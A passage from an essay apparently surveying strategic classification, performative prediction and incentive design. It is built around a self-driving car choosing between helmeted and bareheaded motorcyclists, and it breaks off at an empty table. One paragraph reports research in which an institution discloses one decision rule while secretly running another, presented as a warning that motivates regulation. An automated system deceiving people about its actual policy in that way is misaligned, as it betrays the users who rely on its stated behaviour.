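Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule brings about as the average outcome after everyone has responded to it minus the average outcome before. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

They then prove that anyone who could reliably design rules that encourage improvement could also discover causes. The proof takes two variables known to be linked and treats one as the outcome. It assumes people can change the other without effort but find everything else too hard to change. A rule that improves the outcome then exists only if the changeable variable causes it, so asking the designer for such a rule reveals which way the causation runs. Doing this once for each link would settle the direction of every link in the system, which is generally impossible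 with observational data.

The proof assumes that for every cause, some change to it raises the average value of its effect. This assumption can fail, for example when a cause makes the outcome more variable without changing its average. Miller and colleagues conclude that a designer who does no causal reasoning is unlikely to create good incentives. Good incentives are still possible, since experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge.

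One natural safeguard is to base the rule only on features that cause the outcome. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) illustrates this with a car insurer whose prices depend on a car's safety features and its colour. Both predict claims, but only the safety features affect the chance of one. A driver could therefore get a lower premium by choosing another colour, without becoming any safer. Pricing on causes alone would prevent this. Kühne and colleagues assume that the rule matters to drivers only through its prediction and that drivers cannot alter the outcome directly.

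Using only causal features is neither necessary for improvement nor always possible. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature still brings improvement, because people find it easier to change that feature together with a real cause than to change it alone. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that many observable features cannot be sorted into causal and non-causal. A test score can rise because a student learned or cheated, and the score doesn't show which. Similarly, an observer in a passing car can't tell whether a helmet is sound or an empty shell.

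### Why the helmet case is different

A sound helmet makes a rider more likely to survive a crash, so a car that considers helmets already uses the kind of causal feature that the safeguard recommends. But the policy treats riders better if they have a worse helmet or none, which gives them a reason to protect themselves less.

The policy's improvement is negative on Miller and colleagues' measure. They would count this as gaming, because they count everything that is not improvement as gaming, but a rider who takes off a helmet is not fooling anyone, since the rider really is more vulnerable. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the usual assumption that outcomes stay fixed when features change, and treats learning as predicting both shifts at once. A model of the helmet case would have to predict at least these two shifts.

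It also needs a different standard of success. In the school example, gaming does harm mainly by causing wrong decisions. The unread books waste money but don't make any child worse at school. The car's decisions can all stay correct while more riders die in ordinary crashes, so accuracy is the wrong test for the car. Hardt and colleagues' standard, which compares each decision with the original features, would be even less suitable, because it would count a rider who had just given up a helmet as still wearing one.

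The best-response part of the theory carries over more easily. For their spam filter, Hardt and colleagues define the cost of changing a message as the value the spammer loses, for instance by removing a malware link. The cost of giving up a helmet is likewise the protection lost in ordinary crashes, minus the bother the rider avoids. But removing the malware link makes the message less dangerous to its recipients, whereas removing the helmet makes every later crash more dangerous to the rider. A designer therefore has to count the direct effects of a response as well as its effects on the rule's decisions.

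Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not cover the policy either, because it applies only to monotone rules, under which a better feature never leads to a worse result. A car that aims for people with helmets breaks this condition because it treats them worse for wearing one.

### Rules meant to change conduct

In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) start from how a decision rule affects behavior. In their model, an adjudicator wants to minimize crime and announces in advance how it will decide who is guilty. Each person then chooses whether to commit a crime. The adjudicator sees the person's demographic group and a noisy signal of what they did, then convicts or acquits them.

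Crime brings a person a gain ρ, staying within the law brings ω, and a conviction costs κ. The person commits the crime if

(ρ − ω)/κ ≥ Δ,

where Δ is the chance of conviction for a guilty person minus the chance for an innocent one. Only the difference matters, because a penalty that people face whatever they do gives them no reason to obey the law. Groups may differ in the jobs open to them or in what a conviction costs them, so their crime rates can differ even when Δ is the same.

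Raising Δ never increases crime in any group, so the adjudicator should make it as large as possible in each. The rule that does this convicts whenever the signal is more likely to come from a guilty person than from an innocent one. This rule does not depend on a person's group, so everyone faces the same threshold. The rates of false conviction and false acquittal are also the same in every group.

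An adjudicator who wanted the most accurate verdicts would use group membership, since it helps predict guilt. Suppose the signals of innocent people follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of guilty people one centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that deters most is 0.5, which convicts 69 percent of the guilty and 31 percent of the innocent, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 0.38.

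Suppose the adjudicator instead convicts only when guilt is more likely than not, given both the signal and the group's current crime rate. In a group where 30 percent commit crimes, the threshold rises to 1.35 and Δ falls to 0.28. In a group where 10 percent do, the threshold is 2.70 and Δ is only 0.04. Members of the second group could commit crimes with little risk of conviction, because the adjudicator would attribute almost any incriminating signal to chance. Individuals cannot change their group's crime rate, so the more weight it gets, the less their own conduct affects the verdict.

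This works only if the adjudicator commits to ignoring group membership, even though using it would improve the verdicts once people have acted. The helmet case involves the same conflict between *ex post* and *ex ante*.

In the helmet case, Δ is a rider's chance of being hit in a forced choice if they ride without a helmet, minus their chance if they wear one. It measures how strongly the rule deters riding without a helmet. Δ is zero if the car ignores helmets, −0.5 if it aims for the helmeted rider, and +0.5 if it aims for the bareheaded one, whatever share of riders wear helmets. Jung and colleagues' adjudicator ignores a feature that people can't control so that conduct counts for more. The harm-minimizing car responds to conduct, but it discourages the safer choice.

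The result depends on several assumptions. The signal must depend on what a person did and not on their group. If the evidence is noisier for one group, the best thresholds can differ between groups, and error rates may no longer be equal. The result still holds if police search some groups more than others, as long as error rates are measured only among the people searched. People must also know the rule before they choose how to act. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that models with this timing suit continuing choices such as paying taxes, but not past conduct.

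A more serious limitation is that Jung and colleagues' objective counts only crimes. In the example above, the rule that deters the most crime also convicts nearly a third of innocent people. If the objective also counted wrongful convictions, the best threshold could again depend on the group, because groups differ in how many innocent people are at risk and how much crime a stricter rule would prevent.

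### Why the most accurate rule is rarely the best incentive

The conflict between accuracy and deterrence arises even within a single group. Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, model a population in which each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, and a principal rewards people based on a noisy signal. They prove that the rule that induces the most compliance is almost never the one that rewards people most accurately.

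Compliance is highest when the threshold sits at the signal that compliers and non-compliers are equally likely to produce. That signal is the same however many people comply. Raising the threshold very slightly from there hardly changes compliance, but the principal wrongly refuses a small additional share of compliers and correctly refuses an equal share of non-compliers. If most people comply, the new mistakes outnumber the new correct decisions, so a lower threshold would be more accurate. If most people don't comply, a higher one would be. The same threshold can maximize both compliance and accuracy only when exactly half of the population complies, and Patty and Penn show that this happens for a vanishingly small set of possible cost distributions.

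The theorem assumes that the principal commits to the rule in advance, that people have only two options, that costs vary smoothly across the population, and that higher signals are better evidence of compliance. It proves that the two rules differ, but not that the difference is large. When close to half of people comply, the difference could be too small to matter.

It can also be very large. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) gives an example in which 16 percent of people would comply with no incentive. Compliers' signals centre on 1 and non-compliers' on 0. The first and last rows below are further calculations from the same numbers.

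| Who gets the reward | Accuracy | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals above 0.5 | 69% | 98% |
| Signals above −0.26 | 85% | 91% |
| Signals below −1.55 | 87% | 7% |
| Nobody | 84% | 16% |

*Four rules for the same population. The first induces the most compliance, and the third is the most accurate.*

The most accurate rule rewards people whose signals suggest that they did not comply, because a population that behaves uniformly is easy to classify. The rule makes compliance slightly disadvantageous, so almost no one complies, and the principal can then classify almost everyone as a non-complier. This rule is more accurate than one under which 91 percent comply. Penn's *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) contains a second example, with different costs and a larger reward, in which 13 percent comply under the most accurate rule and 81 percent under the best ordinary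 rule.

Penn and Patty also identify objectives that never lead to a perverse rule of this kind. An objective has this property if the designer never prefers a non-complier to a complier who receives the same decision, and does not prefer the wrong decision for both kinds of people. Maximizing accuracy violates the first condition, because the designer would rather refuse a non-complier than refuse a complier. An objective that rewards people only when they are sufficiently likely to have complied meets both conditions.

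A harm-minimizing car resembles the perverse rule in that it treats people better when the sign of care is missing, but its objective doesn't include making riders alike. A designer who counted deaths would pass Penn and Patty's test. This doesn't settle the helmet case, because such a designer would spare everyone if free to decide about each person separately, while in a forced choice the car has to hit one of the two riders.

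The same paper adds a third option, cheating, which imitates compliance and is easier than complying. The best rule may then have two cut-offs, at least when the signals follow bell curves or certain similar distributions. In one example, cheaters' signals centre on 1.75 and compliers' on 2. The best single cut-off leads 35 percent of people to cheat. Refusing only people whose signals fall between −0.04 and 1.28 reduces this to 21 percent, while compliance slips from 65 to 63 percent and accuracy rises from 61 to 62 percent. This rule gives people less reason to cheat because it also rewards those with very low signals, but many institutions would find that hard to defend in public.

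### When people do not respond rationally

All of these models assume that people choose their best response to the decision rule, though Miller and colleagues need only an approximate best response. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to play their best response exactly.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, replace the assumption with three patterns from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They judge results against a personal reference point, so a loan applicant just short of the threshold makes an effort while one far below it gives up. They also give too much weight to small probabilities, as when someone keeps getting tested for a disease that affects one person in 200.

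A rule designed for rational people can then fail in two ways. Lv and colleagues call the first over-defence, where the designer guards against responses that never come. If the school sets its threshold at 140 and no family buys any books, it rejects every deserving child from a home with 100 to 140. These children are a fifth of all applicants, so the rule makes as many mistakes as the naive rule did when everyone gamed it. The second is under-defence, where people respond more strongly than the designer expected. If anxious parents buy up to 60 books instead of 40, families that started with more than 80 get in, and a tenth of the decisions are wrong.

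Lv and colleagues prove that both failures reduce accuracy when enough people depart far enough from the rational response. They propose building the three patterns into the predicted response before choosing the rule, and they report that this performs well on synthetic and real data. As evidence that people do depart from the rational model when they try to influence a classifier, they cite two 2025 studies, one by Ebrahimi and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues. A designer who adopts the remedy has to estimate the strength of each bias as well as the cost of each change.

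Jung and colleagues' rule that the threshold should not depend on group membership can still hold when people misjudge their chances of conviction. If everyone misjudges them in the same way, the threshold that deters the most crime may move, but it moves equally for every group. The best thresholds do differ if groups misjudge the chances differently, perhaps because they have had different experiences of the police.

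For helmets, the biases have opposite effects. Overweighting small probabilities makes riders more inclined to take their helmets off. But someone who already wears a helmet may treat its protection as the reference point, so giving it up would feel like a loss and count for more than the gain of escaping a rare collision. If riders believed forced choices were ten times as common as they are, loss aversion would have to cut their response to a tenth to cancel the effect.

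## Performative prediction: why a rule can be stable and still do avoidable harm

Performative prediction studies what happens when a designer keeps updating a rule on data that depend on the rule in use. It assumes this dependence without modeling the goals and costs that strategic classification starts from. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes this as the main difference between the two fields, and adds that performative prediction relies on people's data changing smoothly as the rule changes.

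Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was meant to describe. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

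A forecast can come true and still do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients are likely to die. A high score can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. A hospital that checked the model against its records would find the prediction correct.

### Stable rules and optimal rules

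Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the field its basic definitions. They write a rule as a set of numbers θ, such as the weights in a credit score. The distribution map D gives, for each rule, the distribution of data D(θ) that follows once the rule is in use and people have responded. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the cost of applying rule θ to a person with data z. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data it brings about:

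PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk of all rules, with each rule judged on the data that would follow from its own use. A stable rule has the lowest average loss on the data collected under that stable rule, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. To check that a rule is stable, a designer compares all rules on that one set of data, without accounting for how the data would change under a different rule.

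Stability is therefore much easier to check, but it shows less about how good a rule is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber because the data it produces never count against it. Those data generally don't show how a different rule would do once people had adjusted to that one.

### An example with protection

Suppose a system chooses a level of protection θ between 0 and 1, such as how much a vehicle slows down near people. The numbers in this example are invented. Protection causes a delay of ½θ². People's average carelessness is 0.4 + 0.2θ, so they take less care when better protected. Harm equals carelessness times (1 − θ), and the designer wants to minimize harm plus delay.

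If carelessness stayed fixed at some level m, the total m(1 − θ) + ½θ² would be lowest at θ = m. A designer who retrains therefore sets protection equal to the carelessness in the latest data.

| Round | Protection | Predicted cost | Carelessness afterwards | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.48 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.373 |
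| 3 | 0.496 | 0.373 | 0.499 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

*Retraining in the protection example. The predicted cost assumes that people stay as careless as they were in the round before.*

Retraining settles at the stable rule, θ = 0.5. Once people's responses are counted, the total cost of protection level θ is 0.4 − 0.2θ + 0.3θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3, at about 0.367. The stable rule is better than no protection, but it protects too much because the designer treats all the carelessness in the data as given, even though the protection caused some of it.

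The first round brings nearly all the improvement. Each later round raises the actual cost slightly, even though, based on the data, the designer expects a small reduction each time. A designer who started at the optimal rule would also move away from it. Carelessness would be 0.467, and the designer would expect from the data that raising protection to match would cut the cost from 0.367 to 0.358. Instead, the cost would rise to 0.372.

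Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of a new rule into learning and steering. Learning is the reduction in loss on the current data, and steering is the further change in loss when the rule shifts the data. Retraining takes only learning into account. In the first round, learning cuts the loss from 0.4 to 0.32, and steering then raises it by 0.048.

The total leaves out what people gain from taking less care, such as the time a pedestrian saves. If the designer counted those gains, the best level of protection could be higher than 1/3.

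### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that its curve as a function of θ bends upwards everywhere by at least γ. Any fixed set of data then has a single best rule, and a larger γ makes the alternatives more clearly worse. The loss must also be smooth, which means that when a person's data or the rule changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, so that changing the rule by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance people's data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

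If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable rule, and after t rounds

‖θₜ − θ_stable‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ_stable‖.

Changing the rule by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best rule by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before it. In the protection example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.2, so each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.1, then 0.02, then 0.004.

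Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Strong convexity matters more here than in ordinary machine learning. If the loss is linear in θ, the best rule on any data is usually at one end of the range, and they construct a case in which each end produces data on which the other end is best. Retraining then alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

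A sudden jump in people's responses can mean that no stable rule exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this can happen in strategic classification as soon as some people do not respond strategically. Suppose, in the example of the school that admits children by the number of books at home, that one family in ten never buys books to get in, and that the school learns afterwards which children deserved a place. At a threshold of 100, the undeserving families who bought books all end up at exactly 100, so the school raises the threshold to 101, where the same thing happens. By about 119, the school is rejecting so many deserving children that a threshold of 100 looks better on its data, so it returns to 100 and then starts raising the threshold again.

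A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by defining the distribution map in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. When a model's influence is too strong for the original theorem to apply, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that retraining moves the model toward factors in the outcomes that do not depend on it, even when those factors are weak compared with the model's influence.

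### How far the stable rule can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance between any stable rule and any optimal one:

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

Here L_z is the most that the loss can change when one person's data change by one unit. The distance is small if people respond weakly, if changes in one person's data have little effect on the loss, or if the loss curves sharply. In the protection example L_z is 1, so the bound is 0.4, while the true distance is 1/6.

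The bound is often too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable rule can have the highest performative risk of any rule, even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges to that rule. In the paper's construction, this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The same happens in the protection example if carelessness responds more strongly to protection. The table replaces the 0.2 in 0.4 + 0.2θ with other values of ε.

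| ε | Stable protection | Its cost | Optimal protection | Its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.367 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.408 | 0.25 | 0.388 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.400 |

*No protection costs 0.400 in every row.*

Retraining supplies more protection as protection becomes less worthwhile. Once ε passes about 0.28, the stable rule produces a greater total loss than no protection. At ε = 0.6, retraining settles on full protection, which has the highest total loss of any available rule. Nobody gets hurt at that point, and the entire loss comes from delay. Whether the incentive is perverse in Misselhorn and Loh's sense therefore depends on whether the designer's main goal was safety alone or a low total loss.

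"Optimal" also means only that a rule minimizes the designer's chosen loss. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which a bank's predictions about who will repay a loan are partly self-fulfilling. With plausible numbers (a baseline difference μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2), the stable rule predicts that 75 percent of the stronger applicants and 25 percent of the weaker ones will repay, and they do. The optimal rule predicts 83 and 17 percent, but 77 and 23 percent actually repay. Although its predictions are wrong for both groups, its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the applicants more predictable, partly by causing weaker applicants to default more often. A loss that counted defaults or deaths would not reward those extra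 defaults.

### The helmet rule is stable

In the helmet model, r is the chance that the car hits the helmeted rider in a mixed pair. A designer who retrains looks at past encounters and asks which r would have led to the fewest deaths, given the helmets people were wearing. The expected number of deaths in a mixed pair is

r·dH + (1 − r)·dN.

A helmeted rider is less likely to die, so dH is smaller than dN and the sum is lowest at r = 1. This holds whatever share of riders wear helmets. If helmet use fell from 70 percent to 50 or to 5, only the number of mixed pairs would change, and hitting the helmeted rider would still be the less harmful choice within each pair. Retraining on data from any rule therefore produces r = 1 the first time and every time after. The harm-minimizing policy is stable, and it is the only stable rule as long as some riders wear helmets and others don't.

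Adding ordinary crashes to the data would not help. If the policy had led riders to give up their helmets, the data would include more deaths from ordinary crashes. But those deaths add the same amount to the total for every value of r the designer considers, so they don't affect the comparison.

The convergence theorem does not cover this case. It requires a continuous range of rules, but the car either aims for the helmeted rider or doesn't. Treating r as a probability supplies a range, but the loss is then linear in r, so γ is zero and the theorem's condition fails for every positive ε. Retraining still converges, simply because the same choice has the lower loss whatever riders do. The bound on the distance to the optimal rule divides by γ, so it doesn't limit that distance here.

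The stable and optimal rules can be at opposite ends of the range. When riders respond more strongly than the break-even elasticity, the optimal rule is r = 0, but retraining would still select r = 1 every year, even at an elasticity of 1, where r = 1 causes eight deaths for every one it prevents.

### Looking for the optimal rule

To find an optimal rule, a designer needs some information about how the data would change under rules not yet in use. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map from a few deployments and then choosing the rule that does best according to the estimate. In the protection example, two deployments are enough. The designer observes carelessness of 0.4 with no protection and 0.48 with protection of 0.4, draws a straight line through the two points, and calculates that the best level of protection is 1/3. A designer who retrains has the same two observations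 but sets protection to 0.48.

The line is exactly right in this example because the response is linear. In general, the fitted model will be somewhat wrong, and more data will not remove that error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Lin and Zrnic, who find that a moderately wrong model can still beat methods that assume almost nothing, because those methods need far more data. Xue and Sun suggest a more cautious approach, which is to choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across all distribution maps close to the estimated one.

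A second family of methods improves the rule by small steps. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss with the data held fixed. Performative gradient descent, which Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a term for the way the data shift. At the stable level of protection, 0.5, the ordinary slope is zero, so retraining stops. The added term is 0.1, so slightly less protection would be better. The method needs an estimate of how strongly people respond, and small steps reach the optimum reliably only if the performative risk has no other low points where they could get stuck. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex, which rules out such points, if the distribution map meets an extra condition and ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining.

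A designer who knows only an upper limit on ε can instead search the whole range of rules. Each deployment shows what data people produce under one rule. The designer can then calculate how any other rule would do on those data and allow for the largest shift that the limit permits. This can eliminate poor rules without exposing anyone to them. The search is very slow when a rule has many parameters.

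*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) proves that plain retraining can miss the optimum even for simple shifts in the data, and that adding regularization, a penalty on the rule's parameters, to the loss can correct this. In the protection example, a penalty of 0.2θ² would make retraining settle at 1/3. But to choose the 0.2, the designer has to know how people respond, and anyone who knows that could calculate the optimum directly.

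For helmets, the response would be very hard to measure, because the policy's gain disappears if helmet use falls by about 0.01 percentage points. Even if a regulator divided all 9.26 million American motorcycles evenly between two rules and observed each rider once, the standard error on the difference in helmet use would be about 0.03 points, three times that drop. Such a trial would probably detect an elasticity of 1, but it would not detect one just above break-even.

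### Slow responses and hidden rules

The distribution map describes people after they have finished adjusting to the rule. Adjusting could take hours for drivers who follow a navigation app and years for people applying for loans. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews a variant by Brown and colleagues in which today's data depend on yesterday's data as well as on the current rule. Retraining still converges under similar conditions, but the bound on the distance between the stable rule and the best long-run rule grows to 2L_z ε/(γ(1 − ε)), where ε now also limits how much yesterday's data affect today's.

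When people respond slowly to a new rule, it looks better at first than it is. Suppose that protection rises from 0 to 0.4 and that each year carelessness moves half of the remaining way to its new level. The cost drops from 0.4 to 0.32 at first, then rises to 0.344 after a year and eventually to 0.368. A one-year trial would show a saving of 0.056, but the lasting saving is 0.032. A designer who has to learn from real deployments can only wait, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no method that avoids the delay.

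The basic theory also assumes that people respond to the rule actually in use. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop this assumption and let an institution disclose one rule while it applies another. They prove that the institution can then achieve a lower loss than with any single rule. In the helmet case, a manufacturer could announce that its cars hit the bareheaded rider, which would encourage helmets, and secretly program them to hit the helmeted one, which does the least harm in each encounter. This would cause fewer deaths than any honest policy, at least until people discovered the deception. The researchers present the result as a warning. They find that an institution's concern for its reputation is not enough to protect users, and they call for regulation.

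### Tests on simulated and real responses

Nearly all the experiments in this field simulate how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public data set of real borrowers, with features such as monthly income and number of credit lines. They simulated the borrowers' responses by changing these features with a formula, in which each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk of default against a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Retraining converged when the simulated responses were weak enough, but the experiment did not test whether real applicants respond this way.

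This is still the usual approach. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to systems trained jointly by many separate parties and test it on simulated responses. They aim for a stable rule because the optimal one is typically harder to compute. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a study would cover only the rules it tried, might take years, and could be unethical if some of those rules were harmful. They add that the field lacks standard benchmarks and has paid too little attention to people who have only a vague idea of the rule, which is probably normal.

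Real data are easier to use when a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the features it was based on. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9 that estimated the risk of dropping out. If the warnings worked, pupils with high scores would get help and become less likely to drop out, so researchers can look for predictions that make themselves less likely to come true. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. So even if researchers found a clear effect on graduation, they would not know which response had caused it.

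The clearest measurement of a real response comes from online advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study of search results by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21 percent over the second slot's average of about 0.023. A ranking system can clearly change what people click on, but they lose almost nothing by clicking a different link, so this is weak evidence about how readily they would give up a precaution that protects them.

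## Whether a machine should pass over the least harmful act

A designer who retrains on crash data will always find that, in a forced choice, hitting the helmeted rider does less harm than hitting the one without a helmet, even if that policy leads to more deaths overall. To avoid that outcome, the designer would have to make the car sometimes pass over the least harmful act. This is hard to defend at the scene of the crash, where it is too late to influence anyone's choice of helmet and the more harmful act seems to add an injury for no benefit. But if cars always choose the least harmful act, more riders may go without helmets and depend on cars to spare them.

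### Flood plains and Samaritans

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the same conflict on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody lived there, but once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect the houses with dams and levees. People know this, so unless a law forbids it, they build there and the government then builds the levees. If they had known the government wouldn't build any, they would have lived elsewhere.

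Suppose living on the plain is worth 30 to the residents, floods would do 100 of damage to unprotected houses, and levees would cost the government 60. Compared with an empty plain, houses with levees leave society 30 worse off and houses without levees leave it 70 worse off, so once the houses exist, the levees are worth building. A government that could rule out levees in advance would keep the plain empty, because residents would lose 70 by moving there, but this works only if people believe the refusal. If there is more than a 43 percent chance that people will build houses anyway, a government that sticks to its refusal does worse on average than one that builds the levees.

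In general, let S(x, π) be the welfare that results when people choose x and the government later chooses π, and let X(π) be what people choose when they expect π. A government that takes x as given picks the π at which ∂S/∂π = 0. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period example, the best policy instead satisfies

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)·(dX/dπ) = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier choices. It is zero only if people do not respond to what they expect, or if their response does not affect welfare.

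Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available, given what has already happened and that later decisions will follow the same principle. They concede that a policymaker who follows such a policy is hard to fault. The policymaker weighs all the later effects of each decision, but nothing makes them count the effect that people's expectations of it had beforehand. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize calls this the time consistency problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott thought that governments that kept choosing the best action for the current situation would probably converge on the consistent policy, much as retraining converges on a stable rule.

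Patents show that societies already accept some commitments of this kind. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Governments enforce patents anyway, because people would invent less if they expected to lose their patents. Buyers pay higher prices in the meantime, and if the invention is a medicine, some patients may go without. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that committing to a rule still allows different responses to different situations, as long as the rule sets them in advance. For example, a car could be programmed to ignore helmets but steer away from a crowd.

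The economist James Buchanan described a more personal version in 1975, the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan would rather help a person in need than refuse, whatever that person does. The person knows this and has less reason to improve their own situation, so the Samaritan ends up helping someone who might have managed alone. An essay in ProMarket emphasizes what Buchanan called strategic courage, here the willingness to refuse help now, however unpleasant that is, so that people take more responsibility later.

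*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* objects that there is no dilemma if the Samaritan is altruistic enough. In the paper's model, both sides are then satisfied, and neither could do better without making the other worse off. The objection is weaker in the helmet case. A Samaritan gives away their own money, but a car that spares the rider without a helmet endangers the rider with one, who has no reason to be satisfied.

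### The case for commitment

Commitment means binding a system to an announced rule even where breaking it would do less harm in the case at hand. The argument for committing cars to ignore helmets needs four premises:

1. Riders learn roughly what the rule is and take it into account when they decide whether to wear a helmet.
2. If cars always took the least harmful act, this response would kill more riders than the policy saved.
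3. A designer can bind the car to ignore helmets, and riders will believe it.
4. It is permissible to let more harm happen in one encounter in order to prevent greater harm elsewhere.

Riders don't need to foresee every decision. Kydland and Prescott say that partial predictability is enough, and software is more predictable than a person. When a driver swerves in panic, nobody could have expected the choice and few people will hear about it. Software makes the same choice in every car that runs it, so its designers are choosing a policy even if they don't think of it that way. This is a good reason to judge the car differently from the driver.

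The influence on riders may still be tiny. If the elasticity is 0.01, as the survey of Delhi riders suggested, a car that flipped a coin would let about twelve riders die in forced choices for each one it saved by keeping helmets on. If the elasticity is 1, the coin flip would save eight riders for each one it lost. Deaths from discarded helmets rise in proportion to the elasticity, so a designer unsure which of the two figures is right would expect fewer deaths from the coin flip if the higher one has more than about a 12 percent chance of being true. But the designer would need some evidence to give the higher figure that much weight, and the little evidence there is supports the lower one.

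Manufacturers keep updating a car's software, so it may not be easier to bind than a government. Suppose a car decides by coin flip to hit a bareheaded rider, who dies. Investigators would find that the other choice would probably have saved a life, and the family's lawyers would ask why the car didn't make it. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the 2020 report of an independent expert group set up by the European Commission, suggests reviewing the outcomes of such crashes and using them to update the software. That makes sense for correcting faults, but reviews that each look at a single crash would lead manufacturers back to the least harmful act. A car that could not detect helmets at all would be easier to keep to the coin flip.

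The moral objection to commitment is that it uses one person's injury to influence other people. The bareheaded rider whom the car hits gains nothing from the helmets that others keep wearing. The objection applies most clearly to a policy of always hitting the bareheaded rider, which works by threatening such riders with injury. A coin flip only removes an advantage that bareheaded riders would otherwise have at helmeted riders' expense. Even so, someone who would have lived under the harm-minimizing policy may die under the coin flip, partly because it was chosen to influence strangers.

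*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the German commission of that name, offers one reply. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could escape this objection, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, but only if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand.

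Whether ignoring helmets passes this test depends on what it is compared with. Human drivers presumably seldom choose whom to hit by looking for a helmet, so ignoring helmets leaves each group's share of the danger about where it is with them. Compared with a policy of hitting helmeted riders, it makes forced choices more dangerous for bareheaded riders and less dangerous for everyone else. The vaccination argument can't justify that change to the bareheaded riders unless enough of them would wear helmets if cars ignored helmets.

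### Fairness to the careful rider

The helmeted rider also has a complaint about fairness, whatever other riders do. They paid for the helmet and put up with the heat, and the car hits them because they are better protected. The strength of the complaint depends on what they are owed. In the worked model, a crash kills about 9 percent of bareheaded riders and 5.7 percent of helmeted ones. When the car must hit either a bareheaded rider or a helmeted one, four rules divide the danger as follows.

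| Whom the car hits | Helmeted rider's chance of dying | Bareheaded rider's chance of dying | Deaths per 1,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
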